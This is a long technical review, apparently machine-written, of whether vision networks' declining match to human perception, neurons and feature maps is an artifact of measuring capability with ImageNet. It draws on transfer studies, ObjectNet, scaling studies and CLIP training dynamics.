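Accuracy and shape bias have a correlation of −0.96 across these seven networks, but this doesn't show that accuracy on ImageNet requires a nonhuman strategy. All seven learned from the same photographs and labels, and the first two changes raised shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that cropping had a similar effect on the perceptual similarity score, so augmentation could contribute to the decline on more than one measure.

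Random cropping is common partly because it improves ImageNet accuracy, so the use of ImageNet as a benchmark may still be indirectly responsible. If engineers had ranked networks by another score, they might have chosen different augmentation. But this effect would come from how they train networks to do well on ImageNet rather than from cues found only in ImageNet.

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without labels in several ways, then added a classifier on top. SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels and SimCLR's augmentation gave 40.4%, so the augmentation probably explains most of SimCLR's advantage. Another method without labels gave only 14.4%, so fine-grained labels can't be the only source of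 texture bias, although the added classifiers were trained on those labels.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same pair of opposite trends in newer networks. On the cue-conflict images, shape bias fell with accuracy across 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, but rose with accuracy across networks of different designs. They blame the test, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When the networks in the study could choose from all 1,000 classes, they gave the shape's label for only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%.

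Kim and colleagues built a new test from images that contain either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct class. More accurate networks used both cues more, whether the networks differed in training or design, and preferred shape more strongly. Some of the greater use of both cues is expected, since a more accurate network should recognise more images of almost any kind. But the preference for shape is a ratio, so a general improvement doesn't automatically raise it.

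Adversarial training has one of the largest effects on the older cue-conflict test, but the resulting high scores may have little to do with humanlike use of shape. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, it raised average shape bias from 29% to 72% but left object focus almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on shape preference in their own test.

### What shortcuts could still explain

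These results don't rule out another version of the shortcut explanation, in which more accurate networks may use more cues of every kind. Xiao and colleagues' networks got better at recognising both objects and backgrounds, and Kim and colleagues' networks got better at recognising both shapes and textures. A network that gathers evidence from the whole picture would match people's ClickMe maps less well, even if no single background could mislead it. This could help explain why the feature importance maps of more accurate networks are less humanlike, but none of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same networks. Researchers could do so by running ImageNet-9 on the networks that Fel and colleagues compared with the ClickMe maps.

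Shortcuts are a weaker explanation for the other declines, because much of the reliance on them seems to arise in a network's last layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the final layer of a ResNet-50 made it depend less on backgrounds, with little loss of accuracy. Hermann and colleagues could decode an image's shape from AlexNet's intermediate layers more accurately than its texture (77.9% versus 65.6%), although the full network usually classified images by texture. The perceptual similarity score and neural predictivity are computed from a network's internal activity, so shortcuts that enter only at the final layer would not lower them.

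A model can match monkey neurons well without having a humanlike preference for shape. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of the three brain-inspired networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, but its shape bias was only 20.3%, about the same as that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Whether ImageNet is unusual

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) provides the best case for blaming ImageNet. It tests networks on photographs that contain a misleading cue but not the object the cue usually accompanies. These cues strongly influenced every network trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet set, whatever its design. Training first on the larger ImageNet collection weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The paper therefore traces the problem mainly to the training set. Networks might learn similar habits from another collection of photographs, though, so this doesn't show that ImageNet is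 unusual.

Burgert and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on several image datasets. On four other sets of everyday photographs, including flowers and pets, disrupting local shape hurt performance most, as it did on ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch depended on local shape even more than those first trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet training can't be its only source. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. The cues a network relies on therefore vary with the kind of image, but ImageNet resembles other collections of object photographs in this respect.

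Training on captioned pictures from the web doesn't remove background cues either. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pictures, on birds pasted onto different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water but only 70.1% against land. People everywhere photograph ducks on ponds, so a much larger collection will contain the same correlation.

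Tests on natural photographs are harder to interpret, because pictures with unusual backgrounds may be difficult for other reasons. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on animals in common and uncommon surroundings. Two models scored about 10 and 6 points lower in the uncommon surroundings, but these gaps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the backgrounds can't have caused most of the difference. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models resist misleading cues better than smaller ones. Reliance on shortcuts therefore need not grow with capability, even where those shortcuts are common in web photographs.

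## Does the decline persist when capability is measured on other tests?

The decline persists for monkey neurons, at least when the other tests also involve recognising objects. Linsley and colleagues ranked networks by their scores on harder test sets, and the match to the neurons still rose and then fell as scores increased. Networks rank in almost the same order on new photographs of ImageNet's classes as on the old ones, so using the new photographs could hardly make a decline disappear. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well the best networks do on less similar tasks, such as grading eye disease. A decline could disappear if capability were measured on those tasks, but almost nobody has checked.

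### New photographs of familiar objects

Engineers have compared networks on the same 50,000 validation images for more than a decade. If they have tuned their designs to those images, some of the latest accuracy gains are illusory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's collection process to assemble 10,000 new images, now called ImageNet-V2. They used photographs uploaded to the same website at about the same time as the originals, and gave online workers the same selection task.

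Networks typically scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Their order, however, barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well (in percent):

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point of accuracy on the old images therefore brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. If engineers had been tuning networks to the old images, later networks would have gained less on the new ones. Some rankings changed at the very top, where PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet-Large rose from fourth to first. A decline in humanlikeness would look almost the same if plotted against ImageNet-V2 accuracy, only about 10% less steep.

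ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet and its images come from the same kind of search, so it probably shares most of ImageNet's peculiarities. The ObjectNet test set (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) avoids several of them. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following phone instructions that randomized the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom, so the background gives little help in identifying the object. The set contains no living things, and therefore no dog breeds. Of its 313 classes, 113 match ImageNet classes.

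Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on those 113 classes and found a 40–45% drop in performance. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that some of this drop may come from showing whole scenes to networks trained on pictures of single objects, though Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and their backgrounds as not very cluttered. The dispute matters less here because a measure of capability only has to rank networks, and ObjectNet scores rose along with ImageNet scores.

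In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues mainly measured capability by a corrected version of ImageNet accuracy, which accepts any correct label for a picture. They also ranked the networks by original ImageNet accuracy and by three harder tests: ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage; sketches of ImageNet's classes; and ObjectNet. They report similar reversals on all of these measures. The ObjectNet result is the most informative, because neither skill at telling breeds apart nor helpful backgrounds can raise a network's score there.

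This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the decline is an artifact of using ImageNet accuracy to measure capability, but Linsley and colleagues report it in a single sentence, without giving the turning points or the steepness of the declines. It also covers only neurons, not feature importance maps or perceptual similarity. All the networks had finished their training on ImageNet, and all the alternative tests use at least some of its classes.

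### How much a change of yardstick can matter

How far a new yardstick could change the result depends on how closely it tracks the old one. Suppose that, across one set of networks, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of r with another measure of capability and a correlation of h with humanlikeness. The correlation between the other measure and humanlikeness, x, must then lie in the range

x = rh ± √((1 − r²)(1 − h²))

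The first term, rh, is the correlation that ImageNet accuracy accounts for. The second term covers the variation that ImageNet accuracy does not predict, which is a fraction 1 − r² of the variation in the other measure and a fraction 1 − h² of the variation in humanlikeness. These two leftover parts can have any correlation with each other from −1 to 1. If that correlation is 0, x equals rh.

A correlation of h = −0.6 between humanlikeness and ImageNet accuracy would be a fairly strong decline. If another capability measure has a correlation of 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, its correlation with humanlikeness, x, must lie between −0.82 and −0.32, so the decline must remain. If the two capability measures have a correlation of only 0.5, x could be anywhere from −0.99 to 0.39, so the decline could become almost perfect, disappear, or turn into a moderate rise. In this second case, x would be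 −0.3 if the variation in humanlikeness that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict were uncorrelated with the variation in the other measure that it doesn't predict.

By the formula, a negative correlation h between humanlikeness and ImageNet accuracy must stay negative on another test if that test's correlation r with ImageNet accuracy is positive and r² + h² is greater than 1. For h = −0.6, r must exceed 0.8. The decline in perceptual similarity is much harder to remove. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.84 among networks beyond the accuracy at which similarity peaks, so it would stay negative on any test with a correlation above about 0.54 with ImageNet accuracy. They did not test their networks on other tasks, but most of the decline lies between 20% and 66% accuracy, and a network near the top of that range will probably beat one near the bottom on almost any test of recognition.

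The rule applies only to straight-line correlations. If humanlikeness rises steadily up to 70% accuracy and then falls just as steadily, its correlation with accuracy over the whole range may be close to zero, even though accuracy predicts it perfectly. The calculation therefore has to use only networks beyond the turning point. It also can't show for certain what happens at the frontier, because a new test could move the few networks that define the frontier while leaving the overall correlation almost unchanged. But if the networks rank in the same order on the new test, any rise and fall remains, whatever its shape.

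### Transfer to other tasks

Transfer tests measure how useful a network is for tasks it did not originally learn. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks in three ways on 12 other sets of images, including food, aircraft, flowers, textures and scenes. In the first, they left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a simple classifier to its internal activity. In the second, known as fine-tuning, they continued to train the whole network on the new images. In the third, they trained the same design from scratch on the new images.

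The last column of the table applies the formula above to their correlations, again assuming a correlation of −0.6 between ImageNet accuracy and humanlikeness.

| Transfer test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Possible correlation with humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network, same training settings for all | 0.99 | −0.71 to −0.48 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.96 | −0.80 to −0.35 |
| Design trained from scratch | 0.55 | −1.00 to 0.34 |
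| Unchanged network, public copies | 0.37 | −0.97 to 0.52 |

The last row is closer than the first to the studies of humanlikeness, because most of those studies use publicly available copies of the networks. The correlation of 0.99 in the first row seems to be strong support for ImageNet accuracy, but Kornblith and colleagues obtained it by retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used copies that other engineers had published, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant.

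They traced the difference to four training settings common in Inception networks, including dropout and label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly less than certain of the recorded label. Together, the four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on transfer was about as large as the difference between the best and the worst of the 16 networks. So engineers can gain a little accuracy on ImageNet in ways that make a network's internal features much less useful for other tasks, which is the kind of fault the yardstick version depends on.

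This fault may matter for the original Brain-Score results. The apparent decline above 75% accuracy (a correlation of −0.74) arose mostly because ResNets and DenseNets had slightly higher Brain-Scores than the more accurate Inception-like designs. ResNets and DenseNets were also consistently among the best public networks in Kornblith and colleagues' transfer tests. The two studies probably used some of the same trained networks, since they list identical accuracies for Inception v1 and v4.

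If capability were measured by transfer performance instead of ImageNet accuracy, the networks with higher Brain-Scores would therefore tend to rank as more capable. The negative correlation would probably disappear and might become positive. This is an inference from two separate studies, it concerns only a handful of networks, and Kornblith and colleagues did not test all of them. Still, it shows that the choice of capability measure can plausibly decide the result.

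Fine-tuned scores are a less suitable measure here because fine-tuning lets the network learn new features for each task, which largely hides the effect of these training settings. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so the transfer score no longer describes the network that researchers compared with people.

### Tasks further from ImageNet

All 12 of Kornblith and colleagues' image sets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used six from other sources. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83%, fine-tuned them on each set, and searched extensively for the best training settings. The table gives their results for networks above 70% on ImageNet. The last column shows how much their trend line rises in task score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for ten more points of ImageNet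 accuracy.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

None of these correlations is high enough to guarantee that a decline would persist. The highest is 0.44, for melanoma. Even then, if ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.6 with humanlikeness, performance on the melanoma test could have a correlation with humanlikeness anywhere from −0.98 to 0.45.

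Scores may level off because a task is so easy that mediocre networks already do nearly as well as possible. Fang and colleagues checked this for the retinal images by comparing their networks with the winner of a public competition. After they added more varied training images and extra data, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2, which is more accurate on ImageNet, both scored 0.896 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' grades. The winning entry, which combined several networks, scored 0.936. The task therefore left room for improvement, but using the network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not raise the score.

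These tasks aren't obviously better measures of capability, however. Most people can't grade retinal disease or identify proteins, and nobody claims that primate vision evolved to do so. If humanlikeness didn't decline as scores on these tasks rose, that might be because the tasks have little to do with recognising everyday objects. The camera-trap task is the closest to ordinary vision, and ImageNet accuracy did help somewhat there. A version of CLIP with 85.4% ImageNet accuracy did better on the camera-trap images than the networks in the main comparison.

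Newer networks may be even harder to rank on a single scale. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that large general-purpose vision models often improve unevenly from task to task. Its own experiments with two models on five prostate MRI tasks suggest that a model benefits most when its original training resembles the new task. If so, which model is more capable depends on the task, and a decline in humanlikeness might appear on some tasks but not on others.

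### Why yardsticks disagree more about the best networks

Two tests can rank a wide range of networks in nearly the same order and still rank the best ones differently. AlexNet scores about 26 points below PNASNet on ImageNet, so almost any recognition test will put them in the same order. If two networks are half a point apart, their order may differ between tests because of a few difficult images or a small difference in training. Statisticians call this range restriction.

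Suppose two tests have a correlation of r over all networks, and the ImageNet scores of the best networks have a standard deviation k times as large as that of the whole group. If the points scatter around the trend line by the same amount everywhere, the correlation among the best networks is

r(top) = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If two tests correlate at r = 0.95 across all networks, and the more accurate networks have only a quarter of the full spread in accuracy (k = 0.25), the correlation among those networks is only 0.61. It is lower because the differences between networks are smaller while the scatter is the same; the underlying relationship between the tests hasn't changed. If accuracy and humanlikeness correlate at h = −0.6 among these networks, a correlation of 0.95 between the tests would guarantee that the decline persists on the second test, but 0.61 would not. Because the decline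 concerns only the more accurate networks, a high correlation over the whole range does not guarantee that it would persist on another test.

Range restriction doesn't fully explain Fang and colleagues' results. It lowers a correlation without flattening the trend line, but on four of their six tasks the line was almost flat above 70% ImageNet accuracy. Scores on different tests can also correlate strongly over a narrow range. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues retrained all scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet, yet the correlation with transfer performance was 0.99, because uniform training had removed most of the scatter. The public networks in studies of humanlikeness were trained in far more varied ways, so their scores on different tests will probably correlate less.

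### Direct comparisons with humanlikeness

Very few studies relate humanlikeness to a capability measure other than ImageNet. Some that appear to do so still use ImageNet. For example, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* relates how well models match brain scans to their "generalization", which it measures by performance on ImageNet.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, provide some indirect evidence about segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in a picture to a category such as "road" or "tree". They compared six vision transformers, two trained in the usual way on labelled images and four large general-purpose models, including CLIP. They mainly studied how easily people can interpret the features inside each network. In one test, people described what a feature seemed to respond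 to, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions fitted the pictures that activated it.

Across the six networks, this score had a correlation of −0.77 with segmentation accuracy and 0.85 with agreement with human similarity judgments on THINGS, the set of everyday objects used in the odd-one-out task. By the same formula that limits the effect of a new capability measure, the correlation between segmentation accuracy and agreement with the similarity judgments must lie between −0.99 and −0.32. For ImageNet accuracy, the corresponding range is −0.93 to −0.09. So among these networks, those that were better at segmentation tended to agree less with human similarity judgments, and replacing ImageNet with segmentation would not have removed the negative relationship.

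There are only six networks, and neither of the correlations with capability behind these ranges was statistically significant. The networks also differ in how they were trained, which could affect both segmentation and similarity judgments. The result changes with the task, too. Colin and colleagues also tested perceptual grouping, in which a network must identify which patches of a picture belong to the same object. For that task the possible range is −0.45 to 0.60, so the relationship could be negative or positive.

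*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) directly compares how well networks predict people's ratings of street scenes with how well they match brain activity. It uses recordings of electrical brain activity from 63 adults who viewed and rated street scenes in Berlin. Some networks' features predicted the ratings of new scenes with correlations of up to 0.87. But the networks that predicted ratings best did not reliably match brain activity best, and the top predictor was among the worst matches. This resembles a plateau more than a decline. Predicting ratings is also an unusual test of capability, because the ratings are themselves human judgments.

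*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) found the opposite trend in low-level vision. It measured whether models respond to contrast as people do, for example when one pattern makes another harder to see. Among DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, those that responded more like people also tended to perform better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 in magnitude. The comparison covers only a few families of models. Its performance scores also came from the model developers' classification tests, so it only partly shows what happens when capability is measured differently.

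Other researchers have made networks more humanlike and then measured their performance. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes two such efforts. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted networks' internal representations to fit human similarity judgments while preserving the representations' finer structure, and performance on other tasks stayed the same or rose slightly. In 2024, Sundaram and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned on human judgments of image similarity did better than the originals at counting objects, finding particular objects in a collection, and segmentation. So networks can become more humanlike without getting worse at these tasks, just as Fel and colleagues' harmonized networks kept or improved their ImageNet accuracy. But these experiments can't show whether ordinary networks become less humanlike as they get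 better at counting or segmentation.

Even the simplest comparison seems to be missing for feature importance maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) only raises the possibility that networks trained for segmentation match the human maps better than image classifiers do. No published study seems to have plotted agreement with the human maps, or the perceptual similarity score, against performance on depth estimation or an average over many tasks. Researchers could do much of this with existing human data and the public networks that Linsley and colleagues used. They could leave the networks unchanged, fit simple classifiers or segmentation layers on top, and plot the existing humanlikeness scores against the results.

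## Does the decline appear in models trained on other data?

The decline does appear in models trained on other data, but so far mainly in how well they match people's judgments of image quality and similarity. The best evidence comes from a CLIP model trained on captioned pictures. Its agreement with people rose and then fell during training while its accuracy kept improving, and the researchers did not use ImageNet to test it. As models trained on other data become more accurate, their match to brain recordings mostly levels off without falling, and their errors on some kinds of picture become more humanlike. It is unclear whether the absence of ImageNet explains these better results, because the other datasets are usually much larger and the models often learn in a different way.

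### Perceptual similarity in a very large model

Kumar and colleagues found the decline in networks trained only on ImageNet. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, tested whether a larger and more varied training set would prevent it. They trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 4 billion images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels to compare it with Kumar and colleagues' networks. ViT-22B reached 84.2% accuracy, far above any network trained only on these small pictures. Its perceptual similarity score was 64.9, the lowest in the comparison.

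The network's design may explain part of this low score. Before training, ViT-22B scored 62.3, two points below the untrained network in Kumar and colleagues' study. Those two points are about half of the 4.2-point gap between the trained ViT-22B and ResNet-6, the best of their standard networks. But training also raised ViT-22B's score less, by only 2.6 points.

ViT-22B scored low even though it trained on 4 billion other images before ImageNet. The final training on ImageNet could be responsible, since Peterson and colleagues found that the labels a network learned from last had the most influence on its similarity judgments. The result therefore doesn't show that the decline occurs without ImageNet.

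### One model followed through training

*Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by following a single OpenCLIP model from its random starting point to epoch 65 of training. OpenCLIP is a public reproduction of CLIP whose models learn to match pictures from the web with their captions. The researchers measured capability on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures in 100 categories, by checking whether the model matched each picture to the right category name.

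To measure humanlikeness, they used TID2013, which contains 25 pictures, versions of each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and people's ratings of the quality of each version. They measured how similar the model's outputs were for the original and the distorted picture, then correlated this similarity with the ratings.

Accuracy rose throughout training, but the model's correlation with human ratings peaked in the early epochs and then gradually declined. Across saved copies of the model, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with human ratings was −0.795. Copies from one run are not independent, so this figure is weak evidence about other models. But the model's design, training objective and image source stayed the same during the run, so differences between model families can't explain the decline. The curve has the same inverted U shape that Kumar and colleagues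 found in networks trained on ImageNet.

This study replaces ImageNet in all three of its roles, so the decline in agreement with humans about image quality can't be an artifact of ImageNet alone. Web pictures may share some of ImageNet's faults, but a shared fault that caused the decline would be a general feature of web photographs. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one run of one model, on a low-level measure.

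The same model became more humanlike in another respect. It relied heavily on texture at first but less as training went on, and noise in the pictures reduced its accuracy less. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that the model first learns low-level features, which help it judge image quality, and later shifts towards more abstract features based on shape. Texture bias and agreement with people had a correlation of 0.85 over training, but any two measures that fall over time will correlate, so a shared cause remains speculative.

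*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* uses the same ratings and a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers to examine how much the size of the training set matters. Larger networks agreed less with people, and so did networks trained for longer on the same pictures. The paper attributes the effect of longer training to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training pictures.

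Another of its results makes overfitting a doubtful explanation. Networks trained on 1.3 million different pictures agreed with people about as well as networks trained on 13 million when both groups saw the same total number of pictures, even though the first group saw each picture ten times as often. The total amount of training therefore seems to matter more than repetition or variety. But the larger set also comes from ImageNet, so this comparison doesn't show what happens with pictures from another source.

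On some measures, humanlikeness doesn't fall during training. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) tracked whether networks treat pictures as similar when their meanings are related. The match between the two kinds of similarity improved quickly, dipped slightly and then levelled off. Most of the gain came in the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept improving for 50 to 100 epochs. The paper treats the dip as a fluctuation and doesn't base its standard of similarity on human judgments, so it provides little evidence of a decline in humanlikeness.

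### Patterns of error

Models trained on more data often make more humanlike errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people made 85,120 choices in a laboratory, where most saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The models had learned from about one million to one billion images. The researchers ranked the models by their accuracy on the altered pictures, not on ImageNet.

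On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Several models trained on large datasets, including CLIP, scored well on both. On the other twelve sets, which included noisy, rotated and low-contrast pictures, more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors. But those were the sets where models had become more accurate than people, and the lack of improvement may be partly because error consistency depends on accuracy.

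ViT-22B did even better on the same 17 sets. Dehghani and colleagues fine-tuned three copies on ImageNet at different image sizes, and one had the highest error consistency of any model tested until then. Another had a shape bias of 87%, fairly close to the human figure. So a model with one of the lowest perceptual similarity scores also had the most humanlike errors. These copies also finished their training on ImageNet, so doing that doesn't prevent a model from making humanlike errors.

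In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the level of agreement between people.

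Accuracy and error consistency had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.38 across the 45 models, so error consistency did not decline with accuracy, despite the paper's title. Training on web pictures also doesn't guarantee humanlike errors. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captioned web pictures. CLIP was about as accurate as people and agreed with them nearly as much as they agreed with each other, while SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors.

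Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy does not constrain their version of error consistency. But a model without errors would score 0, so the measure could cause some of the shortfall among the most accurate models. Yet four closed models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were more accurate than people and matched human error patterns about as well as another person would. So higher accuracy doesn't have to make errors less humanlike. The role of training data is unclear, though, because the companies don't publish all of it.

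### Brain recordings and scale

Researchers who compare models with the brain often rank them by scale, meaning the number of parameters or training pictures, or the amount of computation. Scale doesn't depend on anyone's labels, so it avoids ImageNet's faults as a benchmark. But it doesn't measure visual ability, because a large network with poor training can be less capable than a small one with good training.

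Gokce and Schrimpf examined both scale and accuracy in the same networks. They trained most of the networks on either ImageNet or ecoset, the dataset of everyday categories, using the same settings for both. The match to monkey neurons levelled off at almost the same predicted limit, 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for ecoset. Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection fell close to the same curves. Those trained on Places365, a set of scenes, matched the neurons less well, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

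The match to neurons also levelled off among the more accurate networks, whether accuracy was measured on ImageNet or ecoset. The ecoset networks were trained and tested on ecoset, and the pictures shown to the monkeys did not come from ImageNet either, so the plateau is not an artifact of ImageNet.

Conclusions about the decline are harder to draw, because it did not appear even in the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained on ImageNet. The decline that Linsley and colleagues report may depend on how engineers trained the public networks in their comparison, or it may begin at higher accuracies than Gokce and Schrimpf's networks reached. Gokce and Schrimpf also fitted curves that can't turn downwards, which could hide a slight decline.

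For the match to primate behaviour, which kept rising, Gokce and Schrimpf measured how closely networks reproduced the pattern of primates' confusions on 240 pictures, and fitted the curve

S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is again the rescaled training computation. This score approaches a perfect 1 as C grows, but very slowly. Ten times as much computation removes only about 13% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The behavioural score also rose closely with accuracy on the networks' own datasets.

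Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* that models' match to brain recordings plateaued across eight datasets from monkeys and people. They fitted curves to their own networks, then checked them against public models, including CLIP models as well as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled pictures. The public models had trained on far more data but followed the same curves and levelled off at similar heights.

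The plateau may occur partly because the best models have reached the measure's ceiling. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that, with the usual linear formulas, the best models predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. Those models differ in training data, objective and design, and the paper notes that Conwell and colleagues reached a consistent result in a large 2024 comparison. If the best models are at the ceiling, this measure can't show whether one training set is better than another.

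In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying model size, length of training and type of picture separately. They used linear formulas to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity in brain scans for four versions trained in the same way on 1.7 billion pictures.

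| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each version is roughly four times as large as the one before, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.002, which suggests another plateau. A larger version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.09, though that average may cover different parts of the brain. This version's match to the brain reached half its final value after about 2% of the training steps, and Raugel and colleagues report no later fall.

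This seems to conflict with the decline in the CLIP model, but the two methods differ. The linear formulas can reweight a model's features to fit the brain, while the comparison with quality ratings uses the model's output unchanged.

*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) measured one kind of similarity to the brain by examining whether a model's early layers match early visual areas and its late layers match later ones. Many models lost this ordering as their size and training data grew, but CLIP models improved. Larger versions of DINOv3 also tended to score better on Raugel and colleagues' version of this test. The decline in layer ordering therefore depends on how a model is trained, but CLIP and DINOv3 differ from ordinary classifiers in both their data and their objectives, so either could be responsible.

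### Separating the data from its size and the objective

CLIP learned from about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet's training set contains, and from captions instead of class labels. To see whether the amount of data explained CLIP's humanlike errors, Geirhos and colleagues compared it with Noisy Student, which had learned from a similar number of pictures (300 million). Noisy Student was very accurate on altered pictures, but its error consistency with humans was poor, so a large dataset alone is not enough to produce humanlike errors. Another network had generated the labels for Noisy Student's extra pictures, so label quality could explain the difference between the two models.

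To test this, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel ImageNet's training pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network classified altered pictures no more accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50. They also found that CLIP's training objective gave very poor results with a ResNet-50, so CLIP's success seems to depend on the combination of its design and objective. These experiments tested accuracy on altered pictures, but a network could make more humanlike errors without becoming more accurate.

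Changing the training objective can have a large effect. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session describes using text-to-image models, which generate pictures from descriptions, as classifiers. One, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, and the models' errors matched human errors more closely than those of any earlier models. They also learned from large collections of web pictures, so comparing them with an ordinary ImageNet classifier can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

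Other evidence shows that the training pictures matter. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its repainted version, made less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one DINOv3 design, one on 10 million everyday photographs, one on as many satellite images and one on as many microscope images of cells. The copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best. But those photographs came from a pool that included ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether ImageNet is better or worse than other everyday photographs.

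*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared networks of the same design trained on different datasets. Those trained on ImageNet predicted neural responses better than those trained on Places365, the captioned pictures used to train CLIP, or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. This is some evidence against the idea that ImageNet is unusually harmful, but the comparison is between average levels of match to neurons and doesn't show whether the match falls as networks become more accurate.

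### A controlled comparison

To isolate ImageNet's effect, researchers would have to change the source of the training images but keep the number of images and the training method the same. They could train one family of networks, at several sizes, on three sets of images. The table shows the results that each explanation of the decline predicts.

| Training pictures | If ImageNet is the cause | If a small dataset is the cause | If greater capability is the cause |
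|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million from ImageNet | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 1.3 million from other sources | No decline | Decline | Decline |
| 100 million from other sources | No decline | No decline | Decline |

All the networks would need the same objective, the same augmentation and the same total number of images seen during training. An objective without labels would be best, because labelled datasets would also differ in their categories. The researchers would save copies of each network throughout training and rank them by their scores on a recognition test unrelated to ImageNet. They would also train each network several times, and train a separate group that finishes on ImageNet to measure the effect of that last step.

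The networks must also become accurate enough for a decline to appear. This is easy for perceptual similarity, which peaks at low accuracies. For neurons and feature importance maps, the decline begins at much higher accuracies, which small networks trained without labels may not reach. If they don't, researchers might have to train them with labels and give both small datasets the same categories. None of the studies described here that used other training data measured feature importance maps, which show the steepest decline.

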